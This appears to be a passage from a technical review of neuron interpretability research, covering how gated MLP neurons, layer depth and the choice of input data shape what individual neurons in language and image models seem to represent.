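In older models such as GPT-2 and Pythia, a neuron applies its activation function to a single readout of the residual stream. Llama, Gemma and OLMo, like many recent models, use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two readouts and multiplies them. In the common SwiGLU version, the activation is

a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Here x is the normalized residual stream, and Swish(z) = z · sigmoid(z). Swish resembles ReLU but dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. The neuron then adds a · w_out to the residual stream, where w_out is its output vector. Arora and colleagues use "activations" to mean these products.

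Either readout can be positive or negative, which gives four combinations:

| Gate readout | Other readout | Swish of the gate | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.81 |
| −1 | −3 | −0.27 | 0.81 |

A positive activation can therefore arise in two ways, perhaps on quite different inputs. The sign of an activation also has no meaning by itself. If we flip the signs of both w_in and w_out, the layer's output stays the same but each of the neuron's activations changes sign. So a list of a neuron's highest activations may leave out half of what it does.

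*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that collects a neuron's strongest examples separately for each combination of signs of the gate and the other readout. Its example is a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector points towards the token "again" and whose two input vectors point away from it. When both readouts were positive, the strongest examples had no obvious pattern. When the gate was positive and the other readout negative, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". When both were negative, the neuron mostly fired where "again" was a plausible next word, as after "once", and made it more likely.

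The "again" examples were the easiest to understand, but their activations were much smaller than those of the other examples. This is typical of a negative gate, because Swish never falls below about −0.28. Looking only at the neuron's largest positive and negative activations would have missed these examples. We can't tell from one neuron how common this is, but it is a good reason to look at all four combinations before calling a gated neuron illegible.

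Gating also affects attribution. If RelP holds the sigmoid part of Swish fixed at s, a neuron's activation is s·g·u, where g and u are the two readouts. Multiplying each readout by its gradient and adding the results gives 2sgu, twice the activation. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such product.

Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may let a layer hold more features while keeping its activity sparse. They also mention mixture-of-experts layers, whose neurons seemed easier to probe in the earlier experiments. Gating multiplies two readouts, which tends to produce values that are usually small and occasionally large. For example, if two independent variables follow bell curves centred on zero, each has a kurtosis of 3, but their product has a kurtosis of 9. However, all three models they tested are gated, so we can't tell from their results whether gating is responsible. Running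 the same test on an ungated model such as Pythia would help.

### Early and middle layers in language models

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues found a clear difference between the early and middle layers of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These models are not gated.

Probing the early layers for compound terms, such as "social security" and "prime factors", found many single neurons that seemed to detect them almost perfectly on the probing data. These neurons fired on the whole term but not on either word in other combinations. On a wider range of text, though, they also fired on many unrelated phrases.

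The model can still recognize a term by combining several of these neurons. Suppose three neurons all fire on "social security" but otherwise respond to different phrases. If each fires with a strength of 1, their activations sum to 3 on "social security" and to at most 1 on any other phrase. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer of Pythia 1B whose summed activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed.

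Only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so the features for these phrases never occur together. The theory described earlier predicts that such features share neurons readily.

The researchers also found that neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers tended to have both large input weights and strongly negative biases. They interpreted this as a sign of superposition, because a high threshold can filter out interference. But in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, negative biases were associated with monosemantic neurons. A negative bias is therefore a weak indicator without other evidence, such as the examples that activate the neuron.

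The middle layers had neurons that seemed to represent the context of a whole passage, such as French text, patent documents or Go code. One neuron in Pythia 1B fired on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such features are important enough to get their own neurons. These features can also occur with almost any word or phrase, so sharing neurons with other features would cause more interference.

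Setting these neurons to zero confirmed that the models use them. Removing one French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest, and it barely changed the loss on other text. The largest model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smallest, so a neuron in the largest model can be just as legible as one in the smallest and still affect the loss far less.

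### What happens as language models grow

On average, larger Pythia models needed fewer neurons to represent a feature, but this varied by feature. Programming languages and facts about people, such as their occupation, became more concentrated in single neurons. Parts of speech and compound terms changed little, perhaps because even the smallest models had learned them.

Some features may also split. A small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and emphasis in online posts. A single-neuron probe for capital letters would then do worse on the larger model, even though that model's neurons are more specific.

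A combination of legible neurons can also look like superposition in a probe's results. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for particular sports, and others for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. No single neuron would detect living female footballers well, but three neurons with clear meanings could detect them together. So if a probe needs several neurons, it is worth checking what each one does on its own.

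### Reading the weights instead of the activations

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, provide newer evidence about depth. Their method needs no input text. It multiplies a neuron's output vector by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens. This gives one number for every token in the vocabulary, showing how much the neuron directly raises or lowers that token's score. If the neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest, these numbers have high kurtosis. (In the theory described earlier, kurtosis measured how a feature varies across inputs. Here it measures how a neuron's effect varies across tokens.)

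To test whether high kurtosis indicates a single concept, they used neurons that other researchers had identified as strongly promoting one concept. The median such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. They also found that vocabulary kurtosis rose sharply early in OLMo 2 7B's training and became concentrated in the middle and final layers.

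This fits Gurnee and colleagues' view that early layers are harder to read neuron by neuron. But early neurons mainly affect later layers, so one could have a single clear meaning without a clear direct effect on the next token.

Kurtosis is also higher for narrow concepts. Suppose a neuron raises some tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000 by the same amount and leaves the others alone. If it raises 100 tokens, the kurtosis is about 1,000. If it raises 10,000, as a neuron for French text might, the kurtosis is only about 8. Kurtosis doesn't depend on which tokens are raised, so 50 words about chess and 50 about cooking give the same value as 100 words about chess. High kurtosis can help to find candidates, but someone still needs to check whether the tokens belong together.

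### Splitting a neuron into directions

Avrahamy and colleagues also use kurtosis to break neurons into simpler parts. Their method, ROTATE, starts from a neuron's weight vector w and searches for another vector v of the same length that minimizes

−λ log(1 + K(v)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

K(v) is the vocabulary kurtosis of v, and λ sets its weight. The first term favours directions that affect few tokens, and the rest keeps v close to the original neuron. After finding one direction, ROTATE masks the tokens that contributed most to its kurtosis and searches again. It does this 50 times per vector. The number of directions depends on this setting, so it doesn't show how many meanings the neuron has.

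ROTATE's directions were tested on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. A language model described each direction, then wrote 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that did not. A direction passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others did. The pass rate was 46% to 71% for ROTATE's directions, 33% to 49% for directions taken from SAEs, and 17% to 25% for a random baseline.

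Depth had no consistent effect. In Llama, 71% passed at layer 18 and 58% at layer 22. In Gemma, 46% passed at layer 4 and 47% at layer 18, but layer 4 was further above its random baseline.

Removing the direction most aligned with an input reduced the neuron's gate readout to near zero, while removing a different direction had little effect. The first result follows partly from choosing the direction that best matched the input, but the contrast suggests that the directions account for different parts of a neuron's behaviour.

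The directions also led to better descriptions of whole neurons, especially for inputs that didn't produce the strongest activations. On inputs ranked 100 to 500 by activation, a language model rated ROTATE's descriptions better than those from an established activation-based method in 63% to 69% of comparisons. A polysemantic neuron may therefore be fairly easy to describe once its parts are known, although a description that combines dozens of directions may not be short.

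### Depth and size in image models

Later layers may be more polysemantic in some image models. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) compares the last two stages of ResNet-50, an image classifier. For each channel, the paper divides the 50 image patches that activate it most into two to five clusters. Its polysemanticity index is high if the clusters are well separated, match different image classes and are easy to name with different words. The median channel in the last stage scored higher than three quarters of the channels in the stage before it.

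The index may depend more on how easily a channel's meanings can be named than on how many it has. High-scoring channels in the earlier stage responded to textures and simple patterns, while those in the last stage responded to things like dog faces and car wheels. A channel that responds to two unrelated textures could get a low score because textures don't match image classes.

The scores are also unstable. Rankings based on 40 patches and on 50 patches had a correlation of only about 0.42. One control is questionable too. Gupta and Kumar compare each channel's clusters with clusters found after a random rotation, but rotation leaves the distances between patches unchanged, so it should not make the clusters worse.

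Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, directly tested people's understanding of individual units. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then decided which of two new images activated it more. The study covered nine models, with 84 randomly chosen units from each and 30 participants per unit.

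In most of the models, a layer's position had little to do with how well people understood its units. The exceptions were two versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, in which units in later layers were easier to understand. The same architectures showed much weaker trends when trained on the smaller ImageNet dataset, so the researchers suggest that large training sets may make later layers easier to understand and earlier ones harder.

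Larger models were no easier to understand. Accuracy was around 80% across the models, compared with 50% for guessing. None did better than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), which has 6.8 million parameters, although the largest had 89 million and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. All of these models are small by current standards, so the result may not apply to much larger ones.

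The 80% also applies only to the easiest version of the test, in which the two new images came from the extremes of the unit's activations. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test in two models with slightly less extreme images, such as those at the 99th percentile, accuracy dropped sharply, even for some units that had been easy to understand at their peak.

### Whether activation density predicts legibility

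The Sparse Transformer's neurons became more legible when training limited how many could fire. We can't infer from this whether the less active neurons in an ordinary network are more legible than the others.

Zimmermann and colleagues looked for this pattern in their image models. They expected units that respond rarely to be easier to understand, because such units might detect something specific. For each unit, they calculated the share of positions at which its activation was zero or negative, averaged over the ImageNet validation images. They also calculated the share of images in which its activation was zero or negative at every position. Both measures were at most weakly related to people's accuracy.

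This is evidence against a strong link, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. With 84 units per model, a correlation of 0.2 would be hard to distinguish from zero. Ordinary image models probably have few units as rarely active as those in the Sparse Transformer, so the test may provide little evidence about very low densities.

The test itself also has a weakness, which is that people can score above chance with examples that should reveal almost nothing about the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the test after replacing the most activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's activation range. People still chose correctly 60% of the time for ResNet-50 and 54% for a vision transformer, probably by ruling out the image that looked like the least activating examples. When scores were measured from these baselines instead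 of from 50%, the vision transformer scored higher than ResNet-50, reversing the original order. The same problem could hide a relationship between density and legibility.

Colin and colleagues therefore designed two other tests. In one, participants saw examples of what activates a feature and clicked where they thought it would appear in a new image. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The researchers compared six vision transformers, using SAE units from each model's final representation, so the results are not about neurons.

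A supervised model scored 86 on the clicking test, where random clicking would score 50. The four foundation models of similar size, which were trained on broader tasks than labelling images, scored between 71 and 80. Models scored higher if their features were more local, meaning each feature was active in a small part of an image. The rank correlation of locality with the clicking score was 0.91, and with two measures of the written descriptions it was 0.99 and 0.82.

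Features with the same activation density can differ in locality. Suppose a model divides each image into 196 patches. One feature fires on a single patch in every image, and another fires on every patch in one image out of 196. Both have a density of about 0.5%, but the first is as local as possible and the second is not local at all. Colin and colleagues left out features active on more than 10% of patches, so we can conclude little about very dense features from their results.

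Their correlations are across only six models and don't show that local features are easier to understand within a model. Zimmermann and colleagues had tested a similar idea on individual units by measuring how much a unit's activation varied between nearby parts of an image. The correlations with legibility were weak, between −0.24 and 0.14.

Six models are also too few to show that capability is unrelated to legibility. Colin and colleagues found no significant relationship between legibility and performance, but all six correlations with image classification and segmentation were negative, from −0.48 to −0.77. More capable models could still be harder to understand.

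The language model neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied give little reason to expect a simple rule relating activation density to legibility. A French neuron could activate fairly often in a multilingual dataset and still be close to monosemantic. A neuron that responds to dozens of rare phrases could be very hard to describe, even though it seldom activates.

A direct test would sample neurons of different densities from the same layer and score their descriptions on examples from the full range of activation. It should report a balanced score as well as F1. As the earlier table showed, F1 tends to favour dense neurons, which could create a misleading correlation between density and legibility.

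### Choosing a layer and a site

The activations just before the down-projection are the best place to start studying individual neurons in a language model. In a gated model, a researcher would record the product and the signs of both readouts, so that they can examine the four sign combinations separately. The MLP outputs and the residual stream may be useful for other purposes, but there is less reason to expect their individual coordinates to mean anything.

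The best layer to search depends on the question. The middle layers are a good place to look for neurons that track the language or type of a text. The early layers are more promising for specific phrases, though detecting a phrase will probably take several neurons at once. Late layers are better for studying how a model chooses its next token, and their output weights can provide a check that doesn't depend on a dataset. These are only starting points, since much of the evidence about depth comes from Pythia and the newer results are mixed.

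If the feature is known in advance, probing every layer is safer than relying on a general rule. The researcher should use one set of examples to choose the layer and another to measure the neuron's performance, because the best result from dozens of layers will look good partly by chance. To find out how legible a layer is, the researcher should instead sample its neurons at random, since searching for high kurtosis or large contributions to one task will favour particular kinds of neuron.

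## Observation: how the choice of inputs changes what a neuron seems to mean

After choosing a layer, a researcher still has to choose the text or images on which to record its neurons. Suppose a neuron fires exactly when an input contains A or B, two unrelated features that never occur together. In one dataset, A occurs in 1% of inputs and B in 0.01%. In another, the rates are reversed.

| Corpus | Density | Share of firings caused by A | Score of the description "A" on a balanced test |
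|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.01% | 99% | 99.5% |
| Second | 1.01% | 1% | 50.5% |
| Equal mixture | 1.01% | 50% | 75% |

The neuron looks like an A-detector in the first corpus, a B-detector in the second, and equally like both in the mixture. Its density is the same in all three, so density can't show that the neuron's apparent meaning has changed.

Looking at more examples from the first corpus helps only slowly. Twenty random firings have an 82% chance of all being A, and it takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one B.

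Top examples also depend on how strongly the neuron responds to each feature. Suppose B always activates the neuron more strongly than A does. A million inputs from the first corpus contain about 100 Bs, so the 20 strongest examples are all B, even though B causes only 1% of firings. Ten thousand inputs contain about one B, so nearly all of the top 20 are A. Sample size alone can therefore change what the neuron seems to mean.

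### The interpretability illusion in BERT

The best-known demonstration of this problem in a real network used BERT, a language model from 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through the model. The sentences came from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT adds a special marker to every input. The researchers used the marker's final-layer vector to represent the whole sentence and treated each of the vector's 768 coordinates as a neuron.

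Neuron 221 had a clear theme in each of the three corpora with published examples, but the themes were unrelated. On Quora, the sentences that activated it most were questions about what particular songs mean. In the question-answering dataset, they began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

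To find out how common this was, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and recorded any pattern they saw. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some the top sentences for a random direction, and some random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether it contained top examples or random ones. Two people judged each set.

| Type of set | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
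|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. The counts for each corpus total only 25 sets for neurons, so this average may come from a small number of neurons. The samples are also too small to show that neurons and random directions are equally easy to interpret, since the margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points. But they show that a convincing theme among the top sentences is weak evidence that a coordinate is special.

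Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. First, the corpora occupy regions of BERT's vector space distinct enough that a linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. Second, similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction within a corpus are often close neighbours, which tend to share a theme. In a different corpus, different neighbours are furthest along that direction. Third, people sometimes see patterns that aren't there. Individual annotators averaged between 0.56 and 1.6 recorded patterns per set.

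The coordinates did carry some meaning, however. The researchers took 915 words that were common in all four corpora and checked whether each became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed one in all four corpora, but that is still far more than we would expect by chance if the corpora were independent. The words with the most consistent trends were mostly very common ones, such as "can" and "is", which a reader looking for a theme in ten sentences would probably overlook.

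### How far the illusion carries over to MLP neurons

BERT's final-layer coordinates do not come directly from an elementwise activation function, so there is little reason to expect features to line up with them. That makes it unsurprising that random directions did just as well as the coordinates. The result could differ for neurons in MLP layers, since Bau and colleagues found that random mixtures of AlexNet's units matched far fewer concepts than the units themselves.

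The effect of the corpus is more likely to carry over to ungated MLP neurons. ReLU preserves the order of the inputs that activate a neuron, so the neuron's top examples are the inputs furthest along a single direction, as they are for a coordinate in BERT. If two corpora occupy different regions of the space, their top examples may again have nothing in common.

One difference between a coordinate in BERT and an MLP neuron is that the neuron has a threshold. The coordinate has ten top sentences in every corpus, even one that contains nothing it represents. A ReLU neuron can output zero on a whole corpus, which leaves no pattern to misread. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared each neuron's top ten activations between pairs of corpora and found that the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every top sentence from one corpus activated the neuron more than every top sentence from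 the other, so a suitable threshold would have removed the weaker set.

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that some MLP neurons should be less prone to the illusion. They studied neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia whose output weights match one token, such as "go", and which should therefore do the same job in any kind of text. They drew their prompts from the Pile, which combines many datasets. Each of the 50 sets of top prompts they checked contained text from at least two of those datasets, and the median was four. This is reassuring, but they did not test whether the pattern was the same in each dataset, and they looked only at the strongest activations.

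Bolukbasi and colleagues called for repeating their analysis on individual tokens and earlier layers. Shi and colleagues discuss the illusion in their 2026 review but cite no such replication on MLP neurons. The closest evidence is probably the compound-term neurons in Pythia, which looked far more selective on Gurnee and colleagues' probing data than on broader text. MLP neurons can therefore produce a similar illusion, but it is unclear how often.

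### Neurons that respond to a word rather than a meaning

A neuron can also seem to have several meanings because of how the researcher sorts the inputs. A neuron that fires on "bank" in sentences about loans and about rivers may combine two concepts, or it may only detect the word.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, separated these explanations with a two-by-two design. They chose 407 nouns and verbs that each have at least two clearly different meanings, using a corpus in which people had labelled the meaning of each word. They then compared MLP activations at the chosen word in pairs of sentences:

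| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (loans) and "bank" (loans) | "bank" (loans) and "bank" (river) |
| Different word | "bank" (loans) and "lender" | "bank" (loans) and an unrelated word |

In all nine models they tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. To measure the size of the effect, they divided this gap by the difference between the top-left and bottom-right cells. If sharing a word adds w to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds m, and the two effects simply add up, the ratio is

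(w − m) / (w + m)

In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so sharing a word mattered about 6.7 times as much as sharing a meaning in the first layer and 1.8 times as much in the last. In Llama 2 70B, the ratio averaged 0.45, which means sharing a word mattered about 2.6 times as much.

Much of this probably comes from the input. The same word usually enters the network as the same vector, and the ratio for these vectors alone was between 0.71 and 0.89. The ratio in the first MLP layer was higher than this baseline in every model that predicts text from left to right, so Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the models amplify the effect. But in most of those models the increase was small, and in GPT-2 the ratio was below the baseline from the second layer on. This looks more like a network that first represents the word itself and gradually comes to represent its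 meaning.

The effect can inflate measures of polysemanticity. When Ait Hou and Hwa applied standard polysemanticity scores to their sentences, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron contained the same word. The figure would probably be lower in ordinary text, because they chose the sentences for their ambiguous words. Correcting for word form changed the classification of 6.5% of the polysemantic neurons in one middle layer of GPT-2, and 10.4% on average across layers. Although they consider this estimate conservative, it suggests that word form explains only a minority of the polysemantic neurons.

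Some of their other evidence is less convincing. They report that 18% to 36% of the SAE units active on the ambiguous words respond about equally to two meanings of a word. One such unit does this for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and fires on 47.5% of all inputs. They say it encodes word form, but a unit that responds to so many words can't be detecting any one of them. Their test finds units that ignore the difference between two meanings, including units that ignore the word altogether. A better test first selected, without using the labels for meaning, neurons in GPT-2 that responded reliably to one word and much less to others. About 67% of these neurons ignored the difference between meanings, and only 0.1% clearly distinguished them.

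The distinction also made model editing slightly more selective. The researchers used ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a model's weights, to change the model's prediction for one meaning of a word without changing its prediction for the other. Restricting the edit to neurons that distinguish the meanings raised the edit's selectivity score from 0.519 to 0.540.

It seems reasonable to call a neuron monosemantic if it fires on the word "bank" in any sense, because it is easy to describe and responds to a single property of the text. But a researcher who tested it only on financial news would probably conclude that it detects financial institutions. Testing it on sentences about river banks, or on sentences about lenders that don't contain the word "bank", would show that this is wrong.

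### Different meanings at different strengths

So far, this section has treated a neuron as either active or silent. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* that the strength of its response may also carry information. They recorded activations on texts labelled by class, such as news stories about world affairs, sports, business, or science and technology. For each neuron, the activations for a class roughly followed a bell curve, and the curves for different classes often had different centres. One neuron in Llama 3.2 3B activated near its science and technology average on stories about computer chips, and more strongly on stories about technology companies' pricing and purchasing.

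To test whether these ranges matter, they tried to make models unable to recognize one class while still recognizing the others. They selected the neurons with the highest activations for that class, which came to 50% of a layer in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama. They then set these neurons to zero, either always or only when the activation was within 2.5 standard deviations of the class average. The table shows the change in accuracy on the news stories, in percentage points.

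| Model | When neurons were set to zero | Target class | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Always | −87.1 | −15.5 |
| GPT-2 | Only within the range | −84.9 | −6.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Always | −93.4 | −66.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Only within the range | −93.5 | −48.4 |

Using the range removed the target class about as well and did less damage to the others. However, Llama still lost almost half of its accuracy on the other classes, so the ranges must overlap a lot. This is expected with such wide ranges, since two bell curves with the same standard deviation would need centres five standard deviations apart for their ranges not to meet. Acting only within a range also changes fewer activations, which would reduce the damage somewhat even if the range had no special meaning. Setting an equal number of randomly chosen activations to zero would be a useful control.

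A related study by some of the same researchers, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025), gives a better idea of how much the curves overlap. In Gemma 2 2B, some neurons had clearly separate curves and others had curves that overlapped completely. The study scored the separation from 0 to 1, and the average on the news stories was 0.37. If all classes are equally common, a neuron's activation provides a share of the information needed to identify the class equal to the square of this score, or about 13% for a neuron with the average score.

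SAE units scored higher on the same stories, at 0.65 to 0.71. But Fereidouni and colleagues gave a perfect score to any unit that was active for only one class, even if it fired on a single story. This rule favours units with low density.

Both studies use "neuron" to mean a coordinate of a layer's hidden state, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did. The results may not apply to MLP neurons, because a neuron that outputs zero on most inputs after a ReLU can't have activations that follow a bell curve. The labels also limit what the studies can find. A neuron might respond to the length of a story or to its use of numbers, and its average activation would still differ between business and sports stories.

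### Top examples or the whole range

Published descriptions of neurons are often based on the inputs that activate them most strongly. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), this seems to be how descriptions are produced on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring neurons and SAE units, although the site's exact procedure is not well documented. The MaxAct* method draws 15 examples at random from the 1,000 strongest activations, but these may still be a small fraction of the total. A neuron with a density of 1% fires 100,000 times in 10 million tokens, so the strongest 1,000 are only the top 1% of its activations.

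Describing a neuron from its top examples can appear to work better than it does. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares descriptions based on top examples with descriptions based on random inputs. For neurons that respond to text, descriptions from top examples scored 0.240 and those from random inputs scored 0.149. But the test used only other top examples, so it could not show whether the descriptions fit weaker activations. Random inputs are also a poor alternative, because a neuron with low density activates on almost none of them. A fairer comparison would replace them with a random sample of the inputs that activate the neuron, and test both kinds of description across the full range of activations.

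Paulo and Belrose adapted their intruder test to check whether an SAE unit's meaning changes with how strongly it activates. A language model judge had to pick the intruder from five passages that all activated the same unit, four from one tenth of its activation range and the intruder from another. If the unit only detected whether one feature was present, the judge should do no better than chance, which is 20%. When four passages came from the top tenth and the intruder from the bottom tenth, the judge found the intruder 51% of the time. With four weak examples and a strong intruder, it succeeded only about 13% of the time, which is worse than chance. Perhaps the strong example looked the most typical, so the judge didn't pick it.

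Something similar seems to happen in image models. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) examines 100 random units in ResNet18, with cutoffs from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 50%. As the range widened, more units matched colours and fewer matched scenes. Part of this may come from the method, which resembles Network Dissection, where units with a low density can't match very common colours. A wider range raises every unit's density, so it could let more units match those colours.

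A neuron's effect on the residual stream is proportional to its activation, so each weak activation matters less than a strong one, but there are usually many weak ones. If a neuron's activations follow an exponential distribution, for example, the strongest tenth account for about a third of its total activation and the weakest half for about 15%. A description that covers only the strongest tenth would leave about two thirds of the total unexplained.

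A better method is therefore to sort a neuron's firings by strength, split them into ten equal groups, and draw the same number of examples from each. This shows what the neuron usually responds to and whether that changes with strength. Top examples are still useful for forming a first hypothesis. They are also reasonable when only strong activations matter, as in an alarm that goes off above a high threshold.

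### Choosing the inputs

The best starting point for a claim about what a neuron does in general is a sample of the model's training data, or the most similar data available. It helps to record the source of each passage and examine the firings from each source separately, because a source that produces slightly stronger activations can otherwise fill the whole list of top activations, even in a very diverse corpus.

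The next step is to test the description on a corpus that wasn't used to write it, as Oikarinen and colleagues recommend. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) proposes drawing many random samples from a single dataset, labelling the neuron on each, and reporting every label that comes up often. This is a good check for noise, but it can't replace testing on a new corpus, because in the two-corpus example, resampling the first corpus would give the label "A" almost every time.

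Rare features need much larger random samples than common ones. Yan and colleagues show that for some measures, the relevant sample size is the number of inputs that contain the feature, not the total. Suppose we want to estimate how often a neuron fires when a feature is present, to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Their bound requires about 740 inputs with the feature. If the feature occurs in 5% of the data, a random sample of about 15,000 inputs is enough, but if it occurs in 0.1%, we need about 740,000. Collecting examples of the feature deliberately takes much less work, but we can't use the resulting dataset to estimate how often the neuron fires in ordinary text.

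Negative examples should resemble the positive ones in everything except the proposed feature. For a neuron thought to detect financial institutions, they would include "bank" in the sense of a river bank and other words that often appear in financial text. A neuron that never fires on a new corpus passes this test automatically, so new positive examples are needed too. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) makes a similar point about SAE units, which can correctly ignore unfamiliar inputs and still be poor detectors of their concept. Labeled datasets can provide both kinds of example, but as *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) points out, they limit the search to concepts someone has already thought of.

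An activation density means little without the dataset, the threshold and the unit of counting. If a neuron fires on 0.1% of tokens, independently from one token to the next, it is active somewhere in about 12% of 128-token passages. Both figures are correct, but they could give readers quite different impressions of how selective the neuron is.

A narrow corpus is the right choice when the question is narrow. A researcher who wants to explain how a model completes Python code, or to monitor a system that receives only medical notes, needs to know what the neurons do on those inputs. A narrow corpus can also make a mechanism easier to isolate, as the subject-verb agreement sentences did for Arora and colleagues. If the model was trained only on narrow data, as the Sparse Transformer was on children's stories, it is natural to test it on that data.

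A narrow corpus cannot show that a neuron is monosemantic in general. If a neuron responds to ten features from ten different fields, text from one field may contain only one of them. The neuron's density may also be very different on other text, and changing its activation could have side effects that the corpus would not reveal. For the same reason, a legibility score from Python code is not comparable with one from general web text. Neurons tested on code may score higher only because the code lacks most of the other features they respond to.
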